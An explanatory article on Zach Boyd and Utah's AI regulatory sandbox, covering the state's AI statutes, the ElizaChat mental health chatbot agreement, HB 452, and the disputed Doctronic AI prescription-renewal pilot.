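# Zach Boyd and Utah's regulatory sandbox for artificial intelligence

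## Who Zach Boyd is, and how Utah's AI law and sandbox work

Zach Boyd is an applied mathematician who has directed Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) since 2024. The Office is a small unit of the state's Department of Commerce. It studies how people and companies in Utah use AI, recommends laws to the state Legislature, and signs contracts that relax a specific state rule for one company's AI product, for a limited time and under supervision. These contracts are called regulatory mitigation agreements, and the whole system is commonly called the sandbox.

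Boyd came to the post from universities and research laboratories, not from law or politics. His biography in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Meet the Staff* lists undergraduate honours at Brigham Young University (BYU), a research post at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a graduate fellowship at UCLA and a postdoctoral position at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He then joined BYU as a professor of applied and computational mathematics. His research group there works on AI, machine learning and mathematical models of social questions in psychology, economics and social networks. He became director of the Office in April 2024 and is on long-term leave from the university. The Office lists nine people, including Boyd, a consultant and a legal intern.

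### The 2024 Act

The job exists because of SB 149 (the 2024 Act), sponsored by Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss. Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 13 March 2024, according to the bill history in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), and it took effect on 1 May. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), the text of the Act, does two separate things.

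Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces a set of statutes against deceptive business practices. Under the 2024 Act, a company that breaks one of them cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the false statement or carried out the act. A person may also be guilty, under a companion clause in the criminal code, of a crime that he commits with the help of generative AI or intentionally prompts it to commit. The 2024 Act also required businesses to disclose, in some dealings, that a customer was talking to a machine, but the Legislature rewrote that duty a year later.

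The bill also created the Office and, within it, the learning laboratory, a programme to research the risks and benefits of AI, test with AI companies whether existing or proposed rules work, and make recommendations for legislation. The definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments", which includes simple scoring models as well as chatbots. The bill appropriated no money.

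The Legislature put the rules on blame and disclosure in the state's general consumer protection chapter and gave the Office a separate chapter that has an expiry date. Those rules would therefore stay in effect if the Office's chapter expired.

In Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, Boyd loosely described the sandbox power as authority to "temporarily relax laws and kind of let the business community experiment", within limits that the Office is comfortable with. Cox told an AI summit that the arrangement was "revolutionizing the regulatory sphere in our country", as Sollitt (2025) reported in the *Salt Lake Tribune*.

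### The learning agenda and the yearly report

The law requires the Office to set a learning agenda, which identifies the uses, risks and policy questions that the laboratory will concentrate on. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as now in force, the Office may consult state agencies, companies, universities and others about the agenda, and must weigh the expertise of those it consults. Before 30 November each year, the Office reports to the Business and Labor Interim Committee, whose legislators meet between sessions. The report must cover the proposed agenda, the laboratory's findings and outcomes, the agreements the Office has signed, and any legislation it recommends.

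Boyd and Margaret Busse, then executive director of the Department of Commerce, presented the first of these reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) is a slide deck, much of which covers hiring a team, writing administrative rules, surveying licensed professionals across the state, and holding a listening tour and focus groups. But it also lays out the method that the Office has followed since. The problems it describes, its three draft proposals for law, and the first regulatory mitigation agreement, with the chatbot company ElizaChat, all concern AI in mental health. A statute on mental health chatbots, HB 452, followed in 2025. For its next agenda, the Office was considering education, healthcare, data privacy, deepfakes, copyright and a broader shield from certain kinds of liability.

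The agreements are meant to inform this work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives gathering evidence as the main reason for making them. A trial should help show whether a rule needs changing and what the new version should contain. The Office cannot change the rule itself; only the Legislature or the agency that wrote it can.

### How a company gets an agreement

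Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, any person or organisation can apply to the sandbox if they have or intend to have customers in Utah, use AI in their business or product, and would benefit from relief. Applicants can work in any field, as long as a state rule hinders them. Most agreements have nonetheless been clinical, which the Office attributes to the state's heavy regulation of medicine and to how far the technology has moved beyond what the old rules anticipated.

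To enter the sandbox, an applicant must show five things under the statute: the technical skill to build and supervise the system responsibly; enough money to meet its obligations during the test; potential consumer benefits substantial enough that they may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement; an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks; and a test whose scale and length are appropriate to the risks. The third requirement is a fairly low bar, since "may outweigh" requires a plausible case rather than proof. That is perhaps unavoidable, because the purpose of the sandbox is to find out whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

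The Office has published its procedure for healthcare products. It begins with an informal conversation, which either side can start. The company then sends a short proposal of two to ten pages, identifying the product, its intended users and the rule it wants relaxed. The Office scores the proposal against a published rubric, discusses it with the company and brings in the relevant government agencies. If the idea passes this review, the company writes an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages and sometimes much longer, explaining what the product will do, how it works, and how the company will introduce it and manage the risks.

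Office staff read the extended proposal, then send it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. Clinical proposals also go to the Office's own advisory network of clinicians and to a working group of the Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians. Applicants must then revise their proposals in response to comments on matters such as which patients the system may handle and when it must pass a case to a human. Most go through several rounds. The Office says third-party evaluators will also vet new proposals.

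If a company lacks a satisfactory answer to a question in the rubric, the Office generally accepts a concrete commitment to build a safeguard later. A company can therefore enter the sandbox partly on promises, so the checks after signing matter a good deal.

The company then either demonstrates the product live or gives reviewers a test version to explore at their own pace. The Office prefers a test version for consumer products and generative AI. The reviewers try to make the product fail, a practice known as red-teaming. If the product includes generative AI, the company must also supply the test cases from its own red-teaming. Along with the product, the company submits its customer agreement, its privacy policy and proof of insurance or another arrangement to cover liability.

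Then the two sides negotiate the contract. The main body contains the ordinary terms, Schedule A explains the relief, and Schedule B is the extended proposal with confidential material removed. The Office publishes all three. The statute also requires the contract to specify limits on the product's use, safeguards, disclosures to consumers and the reports the company will provide for audits.

The law requires the head of the agency that regulates the field to be a party to each agreement, along with the company and the Office, although the Office's outline of the procedure ends with only the last two signing ("both parties"). In the clinical cases, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors, therapists and other professionals. Boyd's office therefore cannot grant relief without the regulating agency's consent.

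### Reports, audits and the end of an agreement

Once the product is in use, the company files monthly data on performance, safety and adverse events, and meets with the Office to review it. Each quarter it files a fuller report, and the Office expects it to publish a public version. The public version should give the trial's current phase, and the dates and benchmark results behind each move to a new phase. It should also compare how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI with how often they disagree with each other. That comparison is sensible, because a 5% disagreement rate would be high if two doctors disagreed 1% of the time but low if they disagreed 10% of the time.

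The Office must audit each participant regularly while the agreement lasts. It has promised to verify the key figures that companies report, starting with those on safety.

The relief applies during a demonstration period, which can initially last up to 12 months. A company that wants an extension must request it at least 30 days before the period ends. The company's annual report, which includes any request for an extension or a change in the law, is due by the end of the eleventh month. The Office may grant up to two 12-month extensions, for a maximum of three years.

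The Office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. The company has no property right in taking part. If the company breaks the law or the contract, the Office may remove it immediately, and the company then faces all the usual civil and criminal penalties.

### What relief can and cannot cover

The weakest form of relief gives the company a period, say 30 days, to fix a violation before the state imposes any penalty. The state may also cap or reduce fines, promise not to take enforcement action as long as the company keeps to the negotiated standards (a safe harbour), or exempt the company from a requirement altogether.

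All of this concerns the state's own enforcement. Federal law still applies, and the Office has specifically disclaimed any effect on the US Food and Drug Administration's power over drugs, software and medical devices. Every state requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify also stays in force, including health privacy rules. A patient or customer who suffers harm can still sue. The Office bars companies in its clinical trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms of use, and requires them either to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or to self-insure. Under the statute, the state is not responsible for losses that arise from a participant's involvement, and an agreement is not an endorsement of the product. On paper, then, the company bears most of the financial risk.

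### The disclosure duty, before and after 2025

The original duty to disclose AI was broad. In 2025 the Legislature passed SB 226, again sponsored by Cullimore and Moss. The enrolled bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), repealed the old section and replaced it with a new set of rules.

| Point | 2024 Act (SB 149) | SB 226 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
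| Which systems count | AI that trains on data, interacts with a person and generates unscripted, human-like output | The same in substance, but its design must simulate human conversation with a consumer |
| Who must answer a question about AI | Anyone who causes generative AI to interact with a person in connection with a statute that the Division of Consumer Protection enforces | A supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction |
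| What triggers the answer | The person asks or prompts | The person makes "a clear and unambiguous request" |
| When licensed or certified professionals must disclose unprompted | Whenever a person interacts with generative AI in the regulated service | Only when the interaction is high-risk |
| Safe harbour | None | No enforcement action if the AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout |
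| Fines | Up to $2,500 per violation; up to $5,000 for defying an order | The same amounts; a violation also breaches the statute on deceptive practices |
| Blaming the AI | No defence | No defence |

An interaction is high-risk if the AI collects sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data, or gives personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on to make a significant personal decision. The statute's examples are financial, legal, medical and mental health advice, and the Division of Consumer Protection can add others by rule. A therapist whose clients use a chatbot must therefore still disclose it. The 2024 wording also required disclosure from a landscape architect whose chatbot helps clients choose shrubs, but the current law probably does not.

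The Office lists SB 226 among the laws it has supported and says it "extended" the 2024 Act by requiring disclosure in consumer transactions and confirming liability. Gluck (2025) wrote in *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, a chart for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that the 2025 bills "narrow" the Act. Gluck is right on the substance, because the 2024 Act already required disclosure to customers who asked, the liability clause carries over, and each change to the triggers reduces how often disclosure is required. According to *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Polk, Cullimore said the original language was too broad and covered many businesses whose use of AI probably posed no significant harm. "Extended" is accurate only in that SB 226 also lengthened the life of the Office's own chapter.

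The safe harbour requires disclosure both at the outset and throughout, so a single notice at the top of a chat is not enough. Gluck's chart presents the two as alternatives, but the statute joins them with "and". The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) now has the same wording, in Chapter 77. The bill numbered these rules Chapter 75, as does older commentary.

It is hard to establish how far Boyd's office shaped SB 226. The office lists the bill among those it supported, but that is weak evidence, because the list also includes SB 149, the law that created the office.

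### The repeal date

The 2024 Act set the Office's chapter of state law to expire after one year, on 1 May 2025, which would have closed the sandbox soon after it opened. SB 332, a bill with no other purpose, moved the date to 1 July 2027. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) contains the bill's text, and *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, dates its enactment to 25 March 2025. SB 226 made the same change. SB 332 is not on the Office's list of laws it has supported.

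The date has not changed since. It appears in the Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025), and the Legislature's staff at the Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel confirmed it in April 2026 in *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026), which lists the chapter among provisions that lapse without any committee having to review them first. Unless legislators act in their 2027 general session, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the learning laboratory and the power to sign agreements will all end in July 2027.

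The disclosure rules and the bar on blaming the AI would survive the repeal because they are in Chapter 77. Chapter 77 takes its definition of AI technology from the chapter that would be repealed, so legislators would need to fix that reference. The companies in the sandbox have more at stake, because any 12-month agreement that began after 1 July 2026 runs past the repeal date, and the Office's chapter has no clause on agreements still running when it expires.

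### The 2026 rewrite

The most thorough revision of the sandbox came in HB 320, which Representative Paul Cutler sponsored with Cullimore and which took effect on 6 May 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) introduced a second kind of contract, the joint interpretation agreement, which clarifies how a law or rule applies to an AI product rather than relaxing a rule as a regulatory mitigation agreement does. A company unsure whether its software amounts to practising a licensed trade could use a joint interpretation agreement to settle the question with the regulator without asking for an exemption. Both kinds follow the same procedure and time limits.

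HB 320 also allows courts, state-funded schools and universities, and local governments to sign agreements. Among public bodies, only state agencies could do so before. The bill made the central power explicit by defining regulatory mitigation as an agreement that permits a company to use AI "despite a law or rule" that might impede it. The 2024 definition listed restitution, cure periods, reduced fines and "other terms", so readers had to infer outright permission from a clause on requirements "expressly waived or modified".

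The Legislature strengthened some supervision requirements and weakened others. It added a duty to carry out regular audits and required every agreement to include terms on consumer disclosures and audit reporting. But it repealed section 13-72-304, which required participants to report any consumer harm, privacy breach or unauthorised use of data to the Office immediately. It also dropped a duty in the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024) to set benchmarks with participants and assess the outcomes, and made the previously required limits on the number of users or the area of a trial optional. The Office still asks for adverse event reports and sets benchmarks, but these safeguards now rest on its rules and on each contract, so their strength depends more on who runs the Office.

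The old law allowed one extension. A House committee set the new limit of two in an amendment that the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recorded on 4 February. The bill also renumbered the main provisions, which matters to anyone reading earlier agreements. Section 13-72-302, on the agreements themselves, became 13-72-401; 303, on eligibility, became 402; and 305, on extensions, became 403. The Legislature also changed the laboratory's stated purpose from encouraging the "development" of AI in Utah to encouraging its "responsible deployment".

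There is little record of Boyd's own part in HB 320. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill expanding authorities for the Office of AI Policy* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a Senate hearing on 23 February, Cutler presented the bill as an update to fit the Office's operational needs, and Boyd was available to give details. Nobody from the public testified, and the committee backed the bill 5–0.

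## Mental health chatbots: the ElizaChat agreement and the 2025 law

Mental health was the first subject that the Office took, in about nine months, from study to agreement to statute. The study began on 1 July 2024. The Office announced its agreement with the chatbot company ElizaChat on 2 December, and the Legislature passed the chatbot law, HB 452, in March 2025.

### Why the Office began with mental health

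Boyd told Government Technology that the choice was deliberate, because new mental health apps were appearing quickly and worried the state. He had explained it more fully in a July 2024 interview, Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*. He said some chatbots seemed "ready to go" but were "really unreliable". Other medical uses of generative AI, such as software that takes notes during an appointment, caused less dispute.

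The law was also unclear. Only a licensed professional may diagnose depression in Utah, so Boyd thought it possible, "maybe even probable", that a company releasing a chatbot to diagnose it would be practising without a licence. Therapists told him they feared that patients would form harmful attachments to chatbots. But a chatbot is available in the middle of the night, may cost less than a therapist, and could lead people to seek help sooner.

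The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy consulted small practices, large hospital systems such as Intermountain Health, national mental health companies, startups, academics and patients. By October 2024 it had spoken with hundreds of people, reviewed the scientific literature and worked with a group of legislators. In its survey of licensed professionals, about 5% of Utah therapists reported that AI had harmed a client, according to the Office's year-end report. This figure does not measure how often chatbots harm their users.

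Boyd presented the results to legislators on 16 October. His slides, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Generative AI in Mental Health* (2024), contain three proposals: consumer protections for everyone who uses these apps, clearer rules for therapists who use AI, and a safe harbour for companies whose products do work that normally requires a licence. Those companies would owe their customers a duty of care, but the state would shield them from claims of unlicensed practice and from some negligence claims if they followed set safety practices. The office rejected two alternatives. It said that licensing the software itself faced "numerous obstacles" and that a ban would stifle innovation, which might also harm consumers.

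### The ElizaChat agreement

ElizaChat is a Utah company with an app that schools can offer to teenagers for talking about relationships, emotions and personal goals. In July 2024 it became the first company to apply to the sandbox. Its legal problem was that a pupil who starts by describing a quarrel with a friend may go on to describe symptoms of depression, and if the app then responds as a therapist would, it may be breaking the licensing law.

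The agreement gives ElizaChat 30 days to correct any instance of the app practising therapy (TechBuzz News, 2024). This period does not authorise the app to provide therapy, and consumer protection law still applies in full.

Because a cure period protects the company rather than the pupil, the conditions attached to it matter more for safety. If a conversation reaches a point where only a therapist may lead it, ElizaChat must connect the user with a licensed therapist and provide support to limit any harm. It must also have a protocol for passing severe cases to trusted adults.

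The company was to begin with trusted testers, including the Office, and add users gradually. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *ElizaChat*, describes a phased rollout in participating school districts, with parental consent, limits on topics, and clear notices that the app is an AI. The company must submit regular reports on performance, safety and outcomes, and the Division of Professional Licensing shares oversight.

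The pilot is meant to establish how well the app identifies mental health risks and how reliably it passes them to a human. A count of escalations isn't enough to measure either, because it omits the cases that the app missed. Finding those requires reviewing conversations that the app treated as harmless.

### Did the app reach pupils?

The only school use on public record is in Illinois. The Record North Shore's *AI chat to support District 112 teens in pilot program* describes a plan to offer the app to 13- and 14-year-olds in Highland Park from 1 May 2025. About 200 pupils were eligible, and 10 had signed up by 24 April. The district's superintendent, Michael Lubelfeld, wanted to give pupils an alternative to general chatbots, which many people already use for therapy and companionship. The article was published before the pilot began, so it has no results.

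There is no comparable public account of pupils using the app in Utah. The Office's page lists no school district, number of users or end date. Boyd said in spring 2025 that ElizaChat was sharing data with the state and that the exchange had been educational for the Office, but the page includes no findings.

It is also unclear whether the agreement is still in force. Without an extension, it would have expired after 12 months, around the end of 2025. The Office's page still described the pilot in the present tense in June 2026, which suggests an extension, but the Office may not have updated the page. No announcement of a renewal or closure is readily available.

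### Guidance for therapists

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy handled its proposal on therapists through guidance, *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025), a 54-page letter prepared with the Division of Professional Licensing. The cover is dated April 2025, and TechBuzz News (2025) reported the release on 30 April. The Office's news page lists the date as April 2024, which must be an error, because the Office did not open until May 2024.

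The letter covers uses ranging from transcribing sessions and drafting treatment plans to chatbot homework and talk therapy conducted by a bot. It says therapists should explain the benefits, risks and data practices to patients and obtain their consent. They should also sign privacy contracts with AI providers, disclose when AI has contributed to a document, and review its output before relying on it. Before recommending a chatbot, a therapist should consider whether the patient is comfortable with technology or likely to become over-reliant on it, and plan for chatbot failures.

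AI tools tend to be less reliable when a question or its correct answer is rare, which is especially relevant to therapy. A chatbot that handles everyday worries well may still fail with an unusual patient, so good average performance does not prove it is safe.

### What HB 452 requires

Representative Moss introduced HB 452 on 10 February 2025, and the final text was ready on 12 March, according to LegiPlex's *Utah House Bill HB0452* (2025). The law took effect on 7 May. Under the enrolled bill, published by the Utah Legislature, a mental health chatbot uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. Its supplier also claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. The bill exempts products that only deliver scripted material, such as guided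 meditations, and those that only match people with human therapists.

The second condition makes it unclear which products the law covers. The Office's year-end report cites a suicide tied to Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, among the harms that prompted its work. A company that offers companionship and never mentions therapy could argue that no reasonable user would take its product for treatment. The law may therefore not cover some of the products that prompted it. Boyd told Government Technology that he expected legislators to look closely at AI companions next.

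Suppliers may not sell or share a Utah user's identifiable health information or anything the user types. There are three exceptions for health information: a healthcare provider may request it with the user's consent, the user may ask for it to go to a health plan, and the supplier may share what is necessary with a contractor that helps run the chatbot, in which case both companies must follow federal health privacy rules. Read literally, these exceptions do not cover messages unrelated to health. This is a problem for a chatbot built on another company's model, since every message goes to that company. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025), a favourable analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, also describes an exception for scientific research. The enrolled bill defines such research but never uses the definition, so there is no such exception.

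A chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business tie. The supplier may not use what a person types to choose which product to advertise or to tailor the advertisement. It also may not use those messages to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The chatbot may still recommend a particular licensed therapist.

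The chatbot must also tell users that it is an AI, not a human, before they first gain access, when they start a conversation after a gap of seven days, and whenever they ask. A person who uses the chatbot daily and never asks could therefore go months without a reminder.

The Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law, and the maximum fines are the same as under the 2024 Act. The division can also ask a court for an injunction or an order making the supplier give up money it received unlawfully. The court may direct that money to injured users. MultiState noted that users cannot sue under the law themselves.

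### The legal defence

The most unusual part of HB 452 is a defence for suppliers accused of unlicensed practice or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law. The defence is affirmative, so the supplier has to prove that it qualifies. To qualify, it must have written a safety policy, filed it with the state, and been following it at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the chatbot's models and training data, its own privacy compliance, and its continuing work on accuracy and safety.

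The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and review, how the company responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, how users can report harmful conversations, and how the company puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. It must also describe how the chatbot is tested, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist.

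MultiState reported that Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, called this standard "one of my favorite provisions" in any legislation. Barkley argues that policymakers often expect perfection from AI, such as driverless cars that never crash, even though the humans it would replace also make mistakes. That is a good reason to compare chatbots with therapists. But the comparison requires an estimate of how often therapy harms patients, and HB 452 provides neither a figure nor a method for finding one. The comparison also leaves out people who cannot get a therapist, for whom a somewhat riskier chatbot might still be an improvement.

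The defence is voluntary, and a supplier that files nothing loses only the defence. Suppliers file with the Division of Professional Licensing, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *Mental Health Chatbot* page confirms; MultiState wrongly named the Division of Consumer Protection. The statute does not require either agency to approve the policy or examine the test results. This is much weaker than the standard Boyd described in July 2024, when he said that the state would not authorise such tools in regulated professions "without clinical evidence that they work". The state can still bring a case and challenge whether the company followed its policy.

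### What came from the study, and what from the sandbox

Much of HB 452 follows the proposals that Boyd showed legislators in October 2024, though the Legislature weakened or omitted several of the more demanding ones.

| Proposal in October 2024 | Result in HB 452 |
|---|---|
| Ban the sale of transcripts and client data | Included, with limits on sharing as well |
| Restrict advertising | Included |
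| Put users' wellbeing before engagement | Only in the voluntary policy |
| Disclose the app's abilities, limits and purpose | Only in the voluntary policy; the compulsory notice covers only the fact that it is an AI |
| Give developers a duty of care | Absent |
| Protect careful developers from licensing claims and some negligence claims | A defence to licensing claims only |
| Require human oversight until safety is established | Absent, although the policy must involve therapists in development and review |
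| Require a third-party safety audit | Regular objective reviews in the voluntary policy, which may be internal |
| Clarify how therapists may use AI | Absent; the 2025 guidance covers it |

The October slides lack other details, including the seven-day rule, the records on models and training data, the measures against discrimination, and the comparison with a therapist's risk. These details may have come from the Office's wider discussions or from legislators.

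Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* credits both the Office's consultations and the ElizaChat agreement, which it says "helped shape" the law. The claim about the consultations is well supported, but the claim about the agreement is true only in a limited sense. Before any agreement existed, Boyd already expected a draft bill by the end of 2024, and the main proposals were public by mid-October. The introduced version of the bill is stamped 7 February 2025, less than ten weeks after the Office announced the agreement. The Highland Park pilot was due to start seven weeks after the bill was final. The Office may have learned something from early testers, but data from a school rollout can hardly have influenced the text.

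ElizaChat could supply a worked example in time for the 2025 law. Its application gave regulators a real product that might cross into therapy, and they had to decide what should happen if it did when they negotiated the terms. The requirement in HB 452 for a real-time response to acute risk resembles the agreement's escalation protocol, although any competent clinician would have suggested something similar. Working with regulators also gives companies influence. At the Office's launch, one developer of mental health AI welcomed the "better opportunity we have to shape policy" (TechBuzz News, 2024). That influence is a reason to want a pilot's results, and not only the company's account of its needs, before changing the law.

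### Utah and the Illinois ban

Illinois took the opposite approach in 2025 with a law that bars AI from performing or advertising therapy without a licensed professional's oversight, according to Kansas BSRB's *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a comparison by the Kansas board that regulates therapists and social workers. Professionals in Illinois may use AI tools but must review and approve any therapeutic output. In Utah, a company can offer a chatbot directly to the public if it follows the state's rules on data, advertising and disclosure. It can also gain some legal protection by documenting its safety work.

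The case for a ban is that therapy patients may be in danger and poorly placed to judge the advice they receive, so a developer should prove its product safe before selling it. Utah's own study found that only some tools were safe and effective, and HB 452 has no procedure for keeping the others off the market. But in an article with the psychiatrist Nina de Lacy, summarised by the SCI Institute at the University of Utah, Boyd argued that a complete end to people turning to chatbots for emotional help is unachievable, and that regulators should weigh the benefits along with the risks and steer people towards safer tools.

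A ban also requires regulators to distinguish support from therapy, the problem that brought ElizaChat to the Office. The app is supposed to support teenagers without providing therapy, so whether the Illinois law would prohibit it depends on what counts as therapy. Utah gave the company 30 days to correct a conversation that became therapy, but under a ban the same conversation could be an immediate violation.

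## AI that renews and writes prescriptions: the medical pilots and the dispute over them

Utah's most disputed agreement allows software from Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew prescriptions. Boyd and Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, signed it on 23 October 2025, and the Division of Professional Licensing signed last, a day later. Margaret Busse announced it on 6 January 2026, describing it as a balance between innovation and consumer safety (Deseret News, 2026).

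Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the Office was interested in refills both as a public health problem and as a way to use healthcare workers efficiently. Patients who run out of refills may stop taking their medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Pavelle said that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. That 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and faster renewals would not help them much.

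### What the agreement permits

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed despite the word "draft". Doctronic's AI may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The original formulary has 192 entries, including vitamin E, ibuprofen, antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes pills and blood thinners.

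A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. The patient then answers questions about their condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software recommends renewal; otherwise, it sends the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also request a physician's review.

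Human review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. The reports also include user complaints and a random sample of cases with personal details removed. Doctronic must tell the Office about any harm it learns of. The agreement lists the rates that Doctronic will measure but sets no minimum for them.

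In return, the Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce the ban on unlicensed practice, or certain telehealth rules, against the permitted renewals. It also gives up some disciplinary powers over the doctor named on a renewal if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since told the public that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". That is wrong for Doctronic's named prescribers, because the state has waived part of its power to discipline them.

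The evidence Doctronic submitted with its proposal covered urgent-care visits rather than prescription renewals. In a study co-written by Doctronic's founders, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another 90 days depends more on what has changed since the last appointment, so most of the relevant evidence had to come from the pilot.

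### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

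A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and the second would also question about 22 of those.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only the disputed renewals, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would have two physicians independently assess the same random sample, including renewals that the first had approved. Boyd reported in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The slides give neither rate, and reviews of disputed cases alone cannot establish how often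 doctors agree in general.

All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the Office has since begun an independent review. Neither press account gives the number of cases behind the percentages, so readers cannot calculate how precise the 91% is. Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small.

The severity of the disagreements is somewhat reassuring. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that Doctronic had rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the Office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet,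 only anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing the overcautious decisions. The Office wrote that it was not "rushing to see that happen". Its caution is sensible, because a change that removes unnecessary escalations may also remove some necessary ones, and the earlier agreement rates would no longer describe the changed system.

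### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension on 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (eight physicians and three physician assistants). The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It dated the agreement to 6 January, the day of the announcement, but the parties had signed it more than two months earlier.

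The Board argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose if necessary, and ask whether the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, it said, a patient may remain on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Board also warned against letting financial motives override patient safety.

Boyd and Mark Steinagel, director of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, refused the next day. In the division's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the state had no financial interest in the outcome, and that the AI had to make the kind of assessment the Board described. In a footnote, they suggested that the Board had sidestepped the state's open meetings law by preparing its letter outside a public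 meeting.

Boyd and Steinagel refused to suspend the pilot mainly because it was still in phase one, with a licensed physician reviewing every decision. That is a strong reason not to suspend it immediately, as long as the reviews are careful. It does less to address the Board's underlying concern, because the agreement was designed to end advance review once the first phase had gone well. In their reply, they did not dispute that the Board had been left out before launch, but they offered to share pilot data, take comments on future proposals, and send staff regularly to the Board's meetings.

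On 13 May the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to Boyd in support of the Board's letter and the call for suspension.

### Records, riskier medicines and liability

By then the Office had examined one of the main clinical objections, that the AI lacked access to patients' full medical records. A dispensing record shows that a patient collected a drug, but not failing kidneys, falling blood pressure or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. According to a remark quoted in Drug Topics (2026), the AI also cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, as a pharmacist can.

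In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to patients' records. Patients who could not supply them would have needed a free telehealth appointment. The Office rejected this requirement because it might exclude the people most likely to benefit. The memo includes an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The Office also noted that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the appointment, and document why those who declined did so.

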